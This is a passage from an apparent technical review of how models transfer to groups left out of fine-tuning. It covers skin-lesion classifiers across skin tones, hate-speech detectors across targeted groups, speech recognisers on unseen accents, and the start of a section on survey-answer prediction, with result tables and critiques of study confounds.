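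Fine-tuning on DDI also introduced new diseases and cameras, but because of the matching, these should have helped about as much on light skin as on dark. The HAM10000 model improved by only 0.02 on light skin but by 0.20 on dark skin, so most of its gain on dark skin probably came from the images of dark skin. Fine-tuning on only the light-skinned patients in DDI would have tested this directly.

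Disease and image type do affect overall performance. The HAM10000 model had an AUC of 0.92 on its original test data and 0.67 on DDI. Removing uncommon diseases from DDI raised the AUC there only to 0.71. Much of the remaining difference may come from the type of image, since the model was trained on close-ups taken through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier, while DDI consists of ordinary clinical photographs. ModelDerm, a third model trained on white and Asian patients, had no gap between light and dark skin once Daneshjou and colleagues removed the uncommon diseases.

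### Foundation models for dermatology

Newer models start from much broader pretraining. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) compared two dermatology foundation models, DermLIP and MONET, with a general image model and a network trained only on skin cancer images. They kept each model's representations fixed and trained a new last layer for each task.

The cancer network's balanced accuracy was 0.62 on the kind of data it was trained on, but 0.21 on a collection mostly of rashes, infections and other non-tumour conditions. DermLIP scored 0.52 and 0.36. On DDI, the gap between the skin types with the best and worst results was between 0.10 and 0.18 for all four models, and the type with the worst results varied from model to model. Kunwor and colleagues conclude that a change in diseases harms performance more than a change in skin tone.

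The evidence about disease is fairly strong. To check the representations without training a classifier, the team counted how many of each image's ten nearest neighbours had the same diagnosis. For the cancer network, this share was 42 percentage points above chance on familiar diseases but six points above chance on unfamiliar ones. DermLIP was 23 points above chance on the unfamiliar diseases. The cancer network's representation had apparently lost distinctions that a new last layer could not restore. With ten labelled images per category, DermLIP reached a balanced accuracy of 0.41 and the cancer network reached 0.19.

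The evidence about skin tone is much weaker. The new last layers were fine-tuned on all the skin types in DDI, so no tone was missing. Each test group also had only 55 to 77 images, about a quarter of them malignant. With groups that small, the best and worst scores among the three would differ by around 0.12 on average even if tone had no effect.

*DermINO* (2025) comes closer to testing performance on missing skin tones. It reports that two other foundation models, PanDerm and MedImageInsight, had no training data from Asian or darker-skinned populations, yet finds that they perform relatively well on skin types III and IV. But it doesn't compare them with versions of the same models trained on those populations.

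Other recent evaluations measure gaps between groups but not how much performance drops when a group is left out of training. *Skin-R1* (2025), which introduces a model that combines images and text, reports accuracies between 46 and 55% across the six skin types, with the lowest on type II. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases* (2025) finds a 0.10 difference in SkinGPT-4's diagnostic accuracy between the lightest and darkest skin. The review *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* combines earlier studies and estimates that AUC is 0.07 lower on darker skin.

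### Other missing groups in HAM10000

HAM10000 is no use for testing transfer to dark skin, but it does allow tests with other attributes. Alloula and colleagues pretrained an image model on ImageNet and then on 2,000 of the archive's images. They fine-tuned it on sets of 3,184 to detect malignant lesions, using the same eleven allocations as for digits and X-rays. These are the slopes of balanced accuracy:

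| Attribute | Difference in malignancy rates | Full fine-tuning | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image source | 10 points | 0.129 | 0.020 |
| Body site (centre of the body or limbs) | 1 point | 0.082 | 0.010 |
| Sex | 11 points | 0.058 | 0.004 |
| Age (under or over 50) | 19 points | 0.049 | −0.011 |
| Random split | 1 point | −0.010 | −0.001 |

With full fine-tuning, leaving out an image source lowered accuracy on images from that source by about 13 points. As with the X-rays, a property of the image mattered more than the patient's age or sex. But the slope for sex was about 15 times as steep as for X-rays. This may be partly because the training sets were much smaller, and a model with few examples is less likely to learn signs of disease that hold for everyone.

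The test set was so small that small slopes mean little. Even the random split had a slope of −0.010 under full fine-tuning, with a standard deviation of just 0.003 across runs, so the repeated runs evidently don't capture all the uncertainty. The slopes for the four real attributes were well above that level with full fine-tuning, but when the team retrained just the last layer, only the slope for image source clearly was.

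Body site fits the latent separation hypothesis poorly. It had the second-steepest slope under full fine-tuning, yet Alloula and colleagues found that lesions on the limbs and on the centre of the body were about as close together in the pretrained representation as two random groups. The two groups' malignancy rates are almost equal, so they can't explain the slope either. The groups may differ in ways that the distance estimates were too noisy to show, since those estimates were high even for random groups in this dataset. Or full fine-tuning may have made the model rely on features that differ between body sites, in which case the distance before fine-tuning would be a poor guide to how much performance drops when one site is left out.

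## Hate speech against groups missing from training

Hate speech can look very different depending on whom it attacks, whereas fluid around the lungs looks much the same in men and women. The subgroup here is the group a post attacks, not the writer's own group. For example, a platform might fine-tune a detector on posts that attack Black people and then need it to catch posts that attack Jews.

In *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) looked for the words most typical of hate speech against each of ten groups. Most were names for the group, many of them slurs, but others came from the group's history or from stereotypes about it. "Oven" and "gas" were typical of antisemitic posts, "terrorist" and "bomb" of hateful posts about Muslims and Arabs, and "bathroom" of hateful posts about LGBTQ+ people. A detector is unlikely to learn from attacks on Black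 people that "oven" can be a sign of hate.

### Ten detectors, each trained on one target

To test transfer, Yoder and colleagues built a separate collection of English posts for each target. For each one, they drew equal numbers of hateful posts from four existing datasets, so that differences between datasets wouldn't look like differences between targets. The non-hateful posts had either no target group or the same one as the hateful posts. About 30% of each collection was hateful. The team fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, on 60% of each collection. They tested each resulting detector on the remaining 40% and on the test posts for the other nine targets, and averaged the results of five runs.

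They measured performance by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful) with recall (the share of hateful posts that the detector flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A detector with 80% precision and 25% recall has an F1 of 38 out of 100.

| People attacked | Detector trained on this target | Average of the other nine detectors | Best of the other nine (its training target) |
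|---|---|---|---|
| Jews | 79.9 | 35.9 | 57.3 (Muslims and Arabs) |
| Black people | 78.2 | 34.8 | 48.5 (women) |
| Muslims and Arabs | 77.0 | 28.8 | 42.4 (women) |
| LGBTQ+ people | 72.4 | 29.1 | 57.3 (women) |
| Asian people | 71.5 | 30.3 | 44.5 (Latinx people) |
| White people | 70.6 | 34.2 | 49.3 (Black people) |
| Women | 70.1 | 25.7 | 39.9 (men) |
| Latinx people | 68.2 | 33.2 | 49.9 (Asian people) |
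| Christians | 52.1 | 35.1 | 51.5 (Muslims and Arabs) |
| Men | 47.2 | 29.3 | 58.6 (women) |

F1 often fell from over 70 on the training target to below 40 on another. A program that flagged every post would have 30% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 46, and 80 of the 90 mismatched pairs scored below that. The detectors may still have learned something useful about the new targets, but F1 alone can't show whether they did. If they ranked hateful posts above harmless ones but scored them all too low, a lower threshold would recover some of the loss, as it probably would for X-rays taken from an unfamiliar angle.

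The collections also differed in size, from 1,816 training posts about Christians to 27,960 about women. That probably explains why the detector trained on attacks on women caught attacks on men better than the detector trained on attacks on men, which had only 1,832 posts. Yoder and colleagues doubt that size had a large effect overall, and some of their results support that view. The LGBTQ+ detector had nearly six times as many posts as the detector for men, but it averaged an F1 of 21 on other targets, while the detector for men averaged 33.

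The scores on the training target may be somewhat too high, because the team duplicated some hateful posts to fill out the smaller collections. If they did this before separating the training and test posts, some posts would be in both. This overlap is unlikely to explain drops of 40 points.

### Category matters more than power

Transfer was better between targets of the same kind. Across the whole set of results, the average F1 was 69 on the training target, 42 on other targets in the same category (race, religion, or gender and sexuality) and 28 on targets in a different category. Yoder and colleagues also trained one detector for each category:

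| Test posts attack people for their | Trained on race | Trained on religion | Trained on gender and sexuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | 76.6 | 56.3 | 48.1 |
| Religion | 73.7 | 78.5 | 48.4 |
| Gender or sexuality | 41.8 | 30.2 | 70.9 |

The detector trained on race did almost as well on religion as the one trained on religion. The two categories overlap, since people who attack Jews may treat them as a race as well as a religion, and many posts treat Muslims and Arabs as one group. The team put posts that fitted two categories into both collections, so the race detector's training data may have included some religious targets.

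Some theorists argue that hate speech against powerful groups differs from hate speech against marginalised ones because it carries no history of oppression. Yoder and colleagues tested whether this difference affects detection. A detector trained on attacks on marginalised groups had an F1 of 61.3 on attacks on dominant groups such as men, Christians and white people. A detector trained on attacks on dominant groups scored 57.9 on the same test, though it had about a twentieth as many training posts. Leaving marginalised groups out of training reduced F1 on attacks against them from 72.8 to 42.1, but the small training set may account for much of that drop.

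This comparison is also easier than the one between categories because marginalised groups include racial, religious and gender groups, so a detector trained on them has already learned from attacks of all three kinds. The team also removed attacks on dominant groups from seven datasets to see if detection of the remaining hate speech would improve. It improved significantly in two, but removing attacks on similarly common non-dominant groups also improved it in two.

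### Similar results are not similar representations

Yoder and colleagues mapped the targets using their transfer results. They reduced each detector's F1 scores on the ten targets to a point on a two-dimensional plot using principal component analysis, which compresses many numbers into a few that preserve most of the variation. Racial, religious and gender targets formed three clusters, but the three dominant groups did not form their own.

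The team made the map from test scores, not from DistilBERT's representations, so it isn't evidence for the latent separation hypothesis. Two detectors are close together on the map if they succeed and fail on the same targets, and using that closeness to explain the successes and failures would be circular. A proper test would run hateful posts about two targets through DistilBERT before fine-tuning and measure how far apart their representations are. The distances might not match the map. In chest X-ray models, the representations of men and women can be almost completely separate even when leaving out one sex makes little difference.

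Shared vocabulary is another possible predictor, and researchers can measure it without testing a detector. In *Reducing Target Group Bias in Hate Speech Detectors*, Shah, Wang and colleagues (2021) took the most frequent words in posts about each of 15 target groups and calculated how many were also frequent in the rest of their dataset. They then trained BERT, a larger relative of DistilBERT, on all the groups together. In their figures, word overlap and accuracy have a correlation of about 0.5, just short of statistical significance for 15 groups. Accuracy was 41% for Black women and 43% for gay men, who both had low overlap, but 86% for South Asians, whose overlap was only slightly higher. Groups with low overlap also tended to have fewer training posts, so the effect of vocabulary is hard to isolate.

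A detector can fail on a new target because the group's name is unfamiliar or because the attacks are. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) presents a benchmark for distinguishing these causes. One test combines unseen targets with familiar threats and insults, another combines familiar targets with unseen threats and insults, and a third uses unseen targets and unseen threats and insults together.

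### Comments that mention a group

The drop was much smaller when Alloula and colleagues ran their allocation experiment on Civil Comments, one of the four datasets that Yoder and colleagues used. They first trained BERT on 17,920 random comments to detect toxicity, then fine-tuned it on sets of 24,000. They divided the comments by whether they mention a topic such as race. The slopes below are averages over comments that mention the topic and comments that don't:

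| Topic | Comments that mention it | Share of those that are toxic | Balanced accuracy, full fine-tuning | AUC, full fine-tuning | Balanced accuracy, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 3% | 26% | 0.094 | 0.089 | 0.000 |
| Race | 9% | 26% | 0.037 | 0.041 | 0.004 |
| Religion | 16% | 13% | 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.000 |
| Gender | 20% | 15% | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| Random split | | 11% | 0.008 | 0.007 | −0.001 |

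With full fine-tuning, the slope for sexual orientation means that balanced accuracy falls by about nine points when one of its two groups is missing. The slope for gender is only about three times that of the random split. Latent separation correlates with these differences, but so do the rival explanations that did well on this dataset, initial accuracy and toxicity rates.

A new threshold would probably not recover much of the loss for sexual orientation. The slopes of balanced accuracy and AUC are almost equal, which suggests that the model became worse at ranking these comments. For X-ray views, by contrast, AUC fell much less than balanced accuracy.

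The losses are probably so much smaller than in Yoder and colleagues' experiment mainly because of the first round of training. If 3% of its 17,920 comments mentioned sexual orientation, the model had already learned from about 540 such comments, including some 140 toxic ones. By contrast, DistilBERT's pretraining included no labelled hate speech. Earlier training on every group would also explain why slopes were near zero when the team retrained only the last layer.

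The fine-tuning data were also broader. Comments that don't mention sexual orientation still include ordinary insults and attacks on many other groups, whereas each of Yoder and colleagues' detectors was trained on attacks against a single target. And toxic comments that mention a group don't always attack it. A comment that calls a gay politician an idiot may be toxic, but a model can detect that without having learned anything about homophobia.

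Part of the difference comes from the choice of measure. Suppose 30% of posts are hateful, and a detector catches 70% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. Its F1 is 72% and its balanced accuracy is 80%. If it catches only 25% of the hateful posts about a new target and wrongly flags 3% of the others, its F1 falls by 34 points but its balanced accuracy falls by 19.

*Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer* also found much better transfer than Yoder and colleagues did. It uses English tweets from five subject areas and reports that transfer from other areas recovers 96% of the performance on a target area. Each area has 20,000 tweets, far more than most of Yoder and colleagues' collections, and tweets on different subjects may contain many of the same insults. The study also covers Turkish, and *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) looks at transfer between 14 languages.

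### Adapting a detector with unlabelled posts

New targets of hate speech can appear quickly, as virologists did during the Covid-19 pandemic. A platform may then have plenty of posts about the new target but no labels for them. *Improving Generalization of Hate Speech Detection Systems to Novel Target Groups* (Ludwig, Dolos and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such unlabeled posts can help detect hate speech against the new target.

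They used a single dataset, HateXplain, so that all the posts were labelled under the same rules. They kept only posts about one of three categories and trained a small recurrent network, not a large pretrained language model, to label posts as normal, offensive or hateful. The table shows F1 averaged over the three labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. The team had already balanced the labels and added versions of the posts translated into another language and back to improve these scores.

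| Training posts | Tested on race | Tested on religion | Tested on sexual orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Religion | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

Ludwig and colleagues point out that detectors generally did best on the category they were trained on. But the detector trained on race was the best of the three on every category, including the two missing from its training data. Race had the most posts, and the amount of training data apparently mattered more than whether it covered the category being tested.

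They then added unlabelled posts from a missing category in three ways. The first blends the representations and labels of pairs of posts. The second trains the network to prevent a discriminator from telling the categories apart, much like the remedy for purple digits. In the third, called curriculum labelling, the detector labels the new posts. The team adds the posts labelled with the highest confidence to the training set, retrains the detector from scratch and repeats the process with more posts.

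The team reports that these methods raised F1 on the missing category by 5.8, 10.2 and 10.7%, from 0.450 to as much as 0.498. However, balancing and translation alone had already raised it to 0.475 without using any posts from that category, so the unlabelled posts added at most 0.023. With curriculum labelling, F1 also rose to 0.488 on the third category, which was entirely absent from the training data, so more than half of that small gain was not specific to the new target.

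Curriculum labelling can also make a detector worse, because the detector trains on any posts it has mislabelled. In one case, a detector trained on posts about race and adapted to posts about religion treated the words "hate jews" as evidence against hate speech. Xi and Singh try to supply the missing vocabulary more directly, with an adaptation method called Tad that includes a lexicon of hate-related terms.

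### Training on one target or on 34

If detectors transfer poorly from one target to another, it may seem best to train a separate detector for each. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, found that a detector trained on many targets did much better. They had eight language models write posts in the voices of 2,285 different characters, about 34 groups, and used six automated judges to label them. They then used LoRA to fine-tune a small language model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, and tested it on 12 targets where it had initially done badly. These are some of the F1 scores:

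| People attacked | No fine-tuning | About 2,000 posts on this target | About 67,000 posts on 34 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants | 25.5 | 73.3 | 87.9 |
| Asian people | 29.2 | 62.5 | 67.1 |
| Women | 23.3 | 55.2 | 79.6 |
| Christians | 33.7 | 37.7 | 86.5 |
| Men | 38.5 | 41.1 | 84.5 |
| Average of all 12 | 28.1 | 55.6 | 79.9 |

The broader training set gave better results for all 12 targets. But it included posts about the tested target, so the experiment doesn't show how a detector handles a target missing from training. The set was also more than 30 times larger, so the gain could come from the amount of data rather than the variety of targets.

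Zhang and colleagues ran a second experiment with training sets of equal size, using a different model and averaging F1 over four benchmarks. With 2,000 posts, going from one target to 34 raised F1 by 0.4 points according to their text and 1.8 according to their table. With 10,000 posts, going from five targets to 34 raised it by 6.7 points according to the text and 2.3 according to the table. Covering more targets seems to help, but by much less than the 24-point difference in the main comparison. They also attribute a gain of 10.2 points to broader coverage of groups, but that figure matches the difference between 2,000 posts on one target and 10,000 posts on 34, so it includes the effect of a larger training set.

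For a platform facing hate speech against a new group, a more useful experiment would train on 33 groups and test on the one left out. Zhang and colleagues' pipeline could easily supply the data, since it produces nearly equal numbers of posts for each group.

### Language models without fine-tuning

A platform can also skip fine-tuning and ask a large language model whether a post is hateful. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-70B had an average F1 of 81.1 over the four benchmarks and Claude Opus 4.6 had 78.6. The best general-purpose model they fine-tuned on their own data, the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B, scored 78.7. Large models therefore do about as well overall without any examples, although the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored only 9.1.

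The performance of large language models still varies by target and topic. On a benchmark of newer kinds of hate, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81.9 for anti-Asian posts but 29.8 for posts related to mask-wearing. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models and found an average AUC of 0.69 for attacks on LGBTQ+ people and 0.57, close to guessing, for attacks on women. Every model had its lowest AUC on either women or Black people. Both groups are among the most common targets in the collections of Yoder and colleagues, so rarity is an unlikely explanation. Posts about them may be harder to classify.

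*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) removes that problem by changing only the group's name in otherwise identical test sentences. The change altered Hy4's verdict on 10.5% of the hateful sentence templates, DeepSeek's on 6.2%, GLM's on 2.2% and MiniMax's on 0.9%. So current models can apply much the same standard to different groups when the wording is the same. But real attacks on different groups often use different words, and a template that changes only the name can't test whether a model recognises "oven" as a threat to Jews.

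## Speech recognition for accents missing from training

People with different accents can say the same words but pronounce them differently, whereas attacks on different groups often use different words. A speech recogniser fine-tuned on some accents therefore already has the vocabulary it needs for a new one, but it may not be able to match that accent's sounds to the words.

Researchers measure transcription errors by word error rate:

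$$\text{WER} = \frac{\text{words replaced} + \text{words left out} + \text{words added}}{\text{words spoken}}$$

In one test, a Vietnamese speaker of English read "at lake linderman i had one canoe very good peterborough canoe". The model transcribed "lake linderman" as "lay lindeman" and "peterborough canoe" as "peterborroug canoes", so it got four of the 11 words wrong, an error rate of 36%. The rate can exceed 100% if a model adds many words that the speaker didn't say.

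### Six accents, each left out in turn

In *Speech Technology for Everyone*, Shibano, Zhang and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0, a speech model pretrained on English audiobooks, on five accents and tested it on a sixth. They used recordings of 24 people, four for each of six first languages, reading the same English sentences for about an hour each. They kept the test sentences out of the fine-tuning data.

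They also fine-tuned models on three speakers with a single accent and tested them on the fourth. The last column gives those results, which show how well a model does on new speakers when it has trained on their accent:

| First language | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on the other five accents | Fine-tuned on this accent only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 23.30% | 18.81% | 14.28% |
| Mandarin | 14.85% | 12.13% | 11.26% |
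| Arabic | 10.95% | 10.10% | 8.56% |
| Spanish | 10.48% | 8.89% | 7.76% |
| Korean | 8.18% | 6.95% | 5.69% |
| Hindi | 6.93% | 6.67% | 5.79% |
| Average | 12.45% | 10.59% | 8.89% |

Fine-tuning on other accents improved recognition of every absent accent, but recognition was still worse than when the accent was included. On average, data from the other five accents produced about half the improvement that the accent's own data did, despite coming from 20 speakers instead of three. The gap was largest for Vietnamese speakers, at 4.5 percentage points. The figures for individual accents are uncertain because each is based on four people, and error rates varied widely among the Vietnamese speakers.

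The loss from leaving out an accent looks smaller when the comparison is a model trained on all the accents. Shibano and colleagues fine-tuned such a model on three speakers of each accent and tested it on the remaining six people. Its average error was 9.96%, only 0.6 points below the average for accents absent from training. The two training sets were nearly the same size, with 18 and 20 speakers. Adding a few speakers of an accent to a varied training set therefore helped less than training a separate model for that accent.

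Both comparisons tested the models on new speakers, so familiar voices could not lower the error. When the team fine-tuned single-accent models on all four speakers and tested them on new sentences from the same people, the average error fell to 7.44%. Part of that gain probably came from having the same voices in the fine-tuning data.

### Training on one accent at a time

The team also tested each of those four-speaker models on the other accents. The table shows the change in error, in percentage points, compared with no fine-tuning. Negative numbers are improvements.

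| Fine-tuned on | Vietnamese | Mandarin | Arabic | Spanish | Korean | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | −11.2 | −1.2 | +2.1 | −0.5 | +0.4 | +2.7 |
| Mandarin | −2.9 | −5.9 | +0.5 | −0.7 | −1.4 | +4.0 |
| Arabic | +0.6 | 0.0 | −4.0 | −0.6 | +1.0 | +0.8 |
| Spanish | −2.6 | −0.9 | +0.1 | −3.8 | −0.3 | +1.7 |
| Korean | −3.2 | −2.7 | +0.7 | −0.4 | −3.2 | +2.2 |
| Hindi | +2.9 | +3.5 | +2.6 | +1.4 | +2.5 | −1.9 |

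Fine-tuning on Hindi-accented speech lowered the error on that accent but raised it on all the others. Fine-tuning on any other accent raised the error on Hindi-accented speech. The error on Arabic-accented speech also fell only after fine-tuning on that accent, though fine-tuning on Spanish-accented speech barely raised it.

Yet fine-tuning on the five other accents together slightly lowered the error rate on Hindi-accented speech, from 6.93% to 6.67%. A model fine-tuned on four people with one accent may learn patterns specific to that accent, while a model fine-tuned on 20 people with five accents may be more likely to learn patterns the accents share. The combined set was also about five times as large, so the experiment can't show whether the improvement came from the variety of accents or the amount of data. In *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent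 Robustness*, Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025) held the total hours of training fixed and found that using more speakers, with less speech from each, improved recognition of unseen accents.

Distance between accents can't fully explain the table. The distance between Korean and Vietnamese is the same in both directions, but Korean data lowered the error on Vietnamese-accented speech by 3.2 points, while Vietnamese data slightly raised the error on Korean-accented speech. One likely reason is that Vietnamese-accented speech had more room for improvement, with an initial error of 23% compared with 8% for Korean-accented speech. Across the six accents, initial error correlates at 0.97 with the gain from fine-tuning on the other five. In chest X-rays and online comments, initial accuracy also predicted which groups gained from their own data.

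### Newer ways of fine-tuning

In October 2026, Dahal, Guragain and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Phonetic Experts Based Low-Rank Adaptation of Conformer Models*, reported a larger improvement on the same six accents. Their method relies on the idea that accents differ in how people pronounce particular kinds of sound, and that many of these differences recur across accents. Instead of one LoRA correction for all speech, it trains six, called experts:

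1. Each expert handles one kind of sound: vowels, stops such as "p", fricatives such as "s", affricates such as "ch", nasals such as "m", or liquids and glides such as "l" and "w".
2. A separate network, trained on audiobooks, guesses which kind of sound each short slice of audio contains. On accented speech it is right only 36% of the time.
3. The method therefore combines this guess with a choice that the main model learns for itself, and applies the two highest-ranked experts to each slice.

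No expert belongs to a particular accent, so the model can use all six on an accent it has never encountered. The team left out each accent in turn and measured these error rates on it:

| First language | No fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Phonetic experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 29.24% | 21.79% | 19.97% | 18.14% |
| Mandarin | 20.56% | 14.25% | 13.05% | 11.76% |
| Arabic | 17.98% | 12.48% | 10.87% | 9.56% |
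| Spanish | 17.08% | 11.88% | 10.41% | 9.21% |
| Korean | 13.47% | 7.90% | 6.66% | 5.21% |
| Hindi | 9.28% | 7.21% | 7.34% | 6.01% |
| Average | 17.93% | 12.58% | 11.38% | 9.98% |

All three kinds of fine-tuning improved recognition of every absent accent, this time including Hindi. LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on five of the six, perhaps because it changes less of what the model learned in pretraining. The phonetic experts did best on all six. The team didn't test six experts without assigned sounds, so some of the gain may come from having several experts.

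These results support the claim that fine-tuning on other accents lowers the error on an absent one, but they don't measure the effect of leaving that accent out. Dahal and colleagues report an error of 10.43% for phonetic experts trained on all six accents and 9.98% for absent accents. This difference doesn't show that absence helps, because the first test was much harder. The model without fine-tuning had an error of 30.82% in the first test and 17.93% in the second.

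A similar problem affects the results in *Contrastive Regularization for Accent-Robust ASR* (Thai, Dhruv and colleagues, 2026). One of the paper's fine-tuned models, WavLM-Large, had an error of 12.47% on accents in its training data and 7.99% on accents missing from it. But the test on missing accents largely reused sentences that other speakers had read in the training data, while the test on familiar accents used new sentences.

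The reused sentences also make it harder to judge Thai and colleagues' method, which trains a model to represent a sentence similarly when different people read it. In a version of wav2vec 2.0, the method cut the error on accents missing from training from 9.98% to 7.41%, a relative reduction of 26%. The reduction was 13% on new sentences from speakers with familiar accents. Some of the larger reduction may come from the model having already trained on the test sentences.

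### When other groups' data does harm

Fine-tuning on other accents doesn't always help. Bagat, Illina and Vincent (2025), in *Mixture of LoRA Experts for Low-Resourced Multi-Accent Automatic Speech Recognition*, repeated the leave-one-out experiment with a small version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. After full fine-tuning on five accents, Whisper recognised the sixth less accurately than before. LoRA significantly improved recognition of every absent accent except Hindi, as did a method that trains a separate LoRA correction for each accent and averages them.

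Thai and colleagues report average errors on accents missing from the fine-tuning data of 17.12% for full fine-tuning of Whisper and 12.55% for the averaged corrections. Whisper's pretraining covered many languages and kinds of recording, so it may have had more useful knowledge to lose in full fine-tuning than a model pretrained on audiobooks.

The harm can be much greater when a whole language is missing. In *WaxalNet* (2026), Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual speech model on 18 African languages and tested it on a nineteenth. They repeated this with seven different languages left out, and error on the missing language always rose, by 6 to 47 points. For Lingala, error rose from 43.7% before fine-tuning to 59.6% after, whereas fine-tuning on Lingala itself reduced it to 29.7%. The model's pretraining had included all 19 languages, so it had apparently lost some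 of its earlier ability. Accents of English are an easier case because the words and spellings stay the same.

### Forty-one African accents

Six accents are too few to show much about which ones transfer well. *AfriSpeech-200* (Olatunji, Afonja and colleagues, 2023) presents 200 hours of English read by 2,463 people with 120 African accents. Of these accents, 41 appear only in the test data. The researchers fine-tuned a medium-sized version of Whisper on the training data and report a relative improvement of 44.4% on unseen accents.

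That figure is the average for only 20 of the 41 unseen accents, the ones listed in the results. Their average error fell from 43.6% to 23.2%, and all 20 improved. For Bini, a Nigerian accent, the error fell from 83.0% to 41.2%. However, a few of the accents were not entirely new. The largest relative gain, 71%, was for speakers who described their accent as both Yoruba and Hausa, and the training data included thousands of recordings of each.

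The 23 listed accents that were in the training data improved less, with average error falling from 27.3% to 22.6%. Error rose for several of them, including Zulu, Afrikaans and Kinyarwanda. Fine-tuning therefore nearly closed the gap in average error between accents in the training data and accents missing from it. Training on the missing accents might still have brought their error well below 23%, but Olatunji and colleagues did not train such a model for comparison.

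Some of the improvement was unrelated to accents. Over 60% of the recordings contain medical text, and the speakers read punctuation marks aloud, as doctors often do when dictating. Fine-tuning could teach Whisper medical terms and the expected way to write numbers and punctuation, which would help with any accent. Fine-tuning also raised Whisper's error on a standard audiobook test from 16.6% to 41.8%, so adapting to this collection made the model worse at other speech.

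### Choosing training accents by distance

If similar accents help each other most, a developer with no transcribed recordings of an accent could fine-tune on its closest neighbours. Owodunni, Yadavalli and colleagues (2024), in *AccentFold*, tried this for the 41 unseen accents in AfriSpeech-200:

1. They trained a speech model to transcribe recordings, identify the speaker's accent and tell medical text from general text, all at the same time.
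2. They ran recordings of each accent through the model and took the median of each number in the resulting representations. This gave every accent a single list of numbers, called its embedding.
3. For each unseen accent, they picked the 20 accents with the most similar embeddings. They used cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction.
4. They fine-tuned another pretrained model, XLS-R, on recordings of those 20 accents.

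The embeddings seem to capture real relationships between accents. Accents from the same region or language family tended to lie close together, and speakers who reported both Igbo and Yoruba accents fell between those two groups.

Choosing accents by learned distance gave an average error of 33.2%, compared with 34.8% for the 20 geographically closest accents and 36.7% for 20 random ones. The improvement over geography was only 1.6 points. The team varied the number of training accents only for Bini, where the choice of accents mattered less as the number grew.

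Part of the advantage could come from larger training sets, because Owodunni and colleagues did not keep the sets the same size. The collection has over 15,000 recordings of Yoruba-accented speech but fewer than 200 for many other accents. A random choice of 20 of the 71 training accents would leave out Yoruba 72% of the time. Many of the unseen accents are Nigerian, so their nearest neighbours may include Yoruba and other Nigerian accents that have thousands of recordings more often than a random choice would.

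It is also unclear what the error rates measure, because the paper describes the test set in one place as recordings of the target accent alone and in another as recordings of all 108 test accents. The second description fits the results better, since the average errors for the 41 targets have a standard deviation of only 1.3 points, whereas the fine-tuned Whisper model's errors on 20 of the same accents have a standard deviation of about eight points. If the test set did include all 108 accents, the results show that the chosen neighbours were good training data for African accents in general, but not that they were especially good for the target.

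*AccentFold* is therefore only weak evidence that distance between accents predicts transfer. A stronger test would be to fine-tune separate models on near and distant accents, using equal amounts of data, then score each model on the target accent alone. Even if the method works, a developer needs some recordings of the target accent, but not transcripts, to find the accents closest to it.

Results for native and other varieties of English also suggest that similarity to the training accents matters. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts with Intermediate CTC Supervision for Accented Speech Recognition*, fine-tuned models on speech from Australia, Canada, England, Scotland and the United States. Their best model had an error rate of 6.3% on Welsh speakers and 7.7% on New Zealanders, whose accents were missing from the training data, compared with 7.8% on Canadians, whose accent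 was included. The error rate was 17.9% on speakers from Singapore, whose accent was also missing. However, no model was trained on the missing accents for comparison, so the Singaporean recordings may simply be harder to transcribe.

Speech synthesis provides some contrary evidence. In *Non-Standard Accent TTS Support via Large Multi-Accent Frontend Pronunciation Knowledge Transfer*, Berger, Sun and Richmond (2025) found that the similarity of accents had only a weak influence on how well pronunciation knowledge transferred between them. They measured similarity by how many changes turn one accent's pronunciations into another's. Their model predicts pronunciations from written words, so it doesn't have to recognise an unfamiliar accent from sound.

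## Predicting the survey answers of groups missing from training

The correct prediction for a poll question depends on the group being polled, whereas a spoken sentence has one correct transcript whatever the speaker's accent. If 60% of one group and 30% of another support a law, a model that predicts the same level of support for both will make errors that add up to at least 30 percentage points.

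Similar representations were a reason to expect good transfer for digits and X-rays, but representation invariance is the wrong aim for polls. A model that represented young and old people identically would predict the same answers for both and be wrong about at least one of them wherever they disagree. To do well on an unseen group, a model has to place that group correctly among the ones it has learned about.

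Without special training, language models have not been good at predicting how groups answer surveys. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) scored 45 models on a scale where 0 is no better than giving every answer equal probability and 100 is a perfect match. The best model scored 40.8, and the models did worst on religious and ideological groups. Those models are now old, but their low scores explain why researchers began fine-tuning on survey data.

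### Measuring the match

Suh and colleagues built a training set called SubPOP from 3,229 multiple-choice questions in Pew Research Center polls. Each training example contains the name of one of 22 groups of Americans, a question, and the share of the group that chose each answer. Fine-tuning adjusts the model so that the probability it assigns to each answer letter matches that answer's share. It penalizes the model most for giving little probability to an answer that many people chose.

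The team tested the models on OpinionQA, a set of about 500 other Pew questions on which groups tend to disagree. They measured errors by Wasserstein distance, which takes the order of the answers into account. For a question with $K$ ordered answers, it is

$$W = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} |F(k) - G(k)|$$

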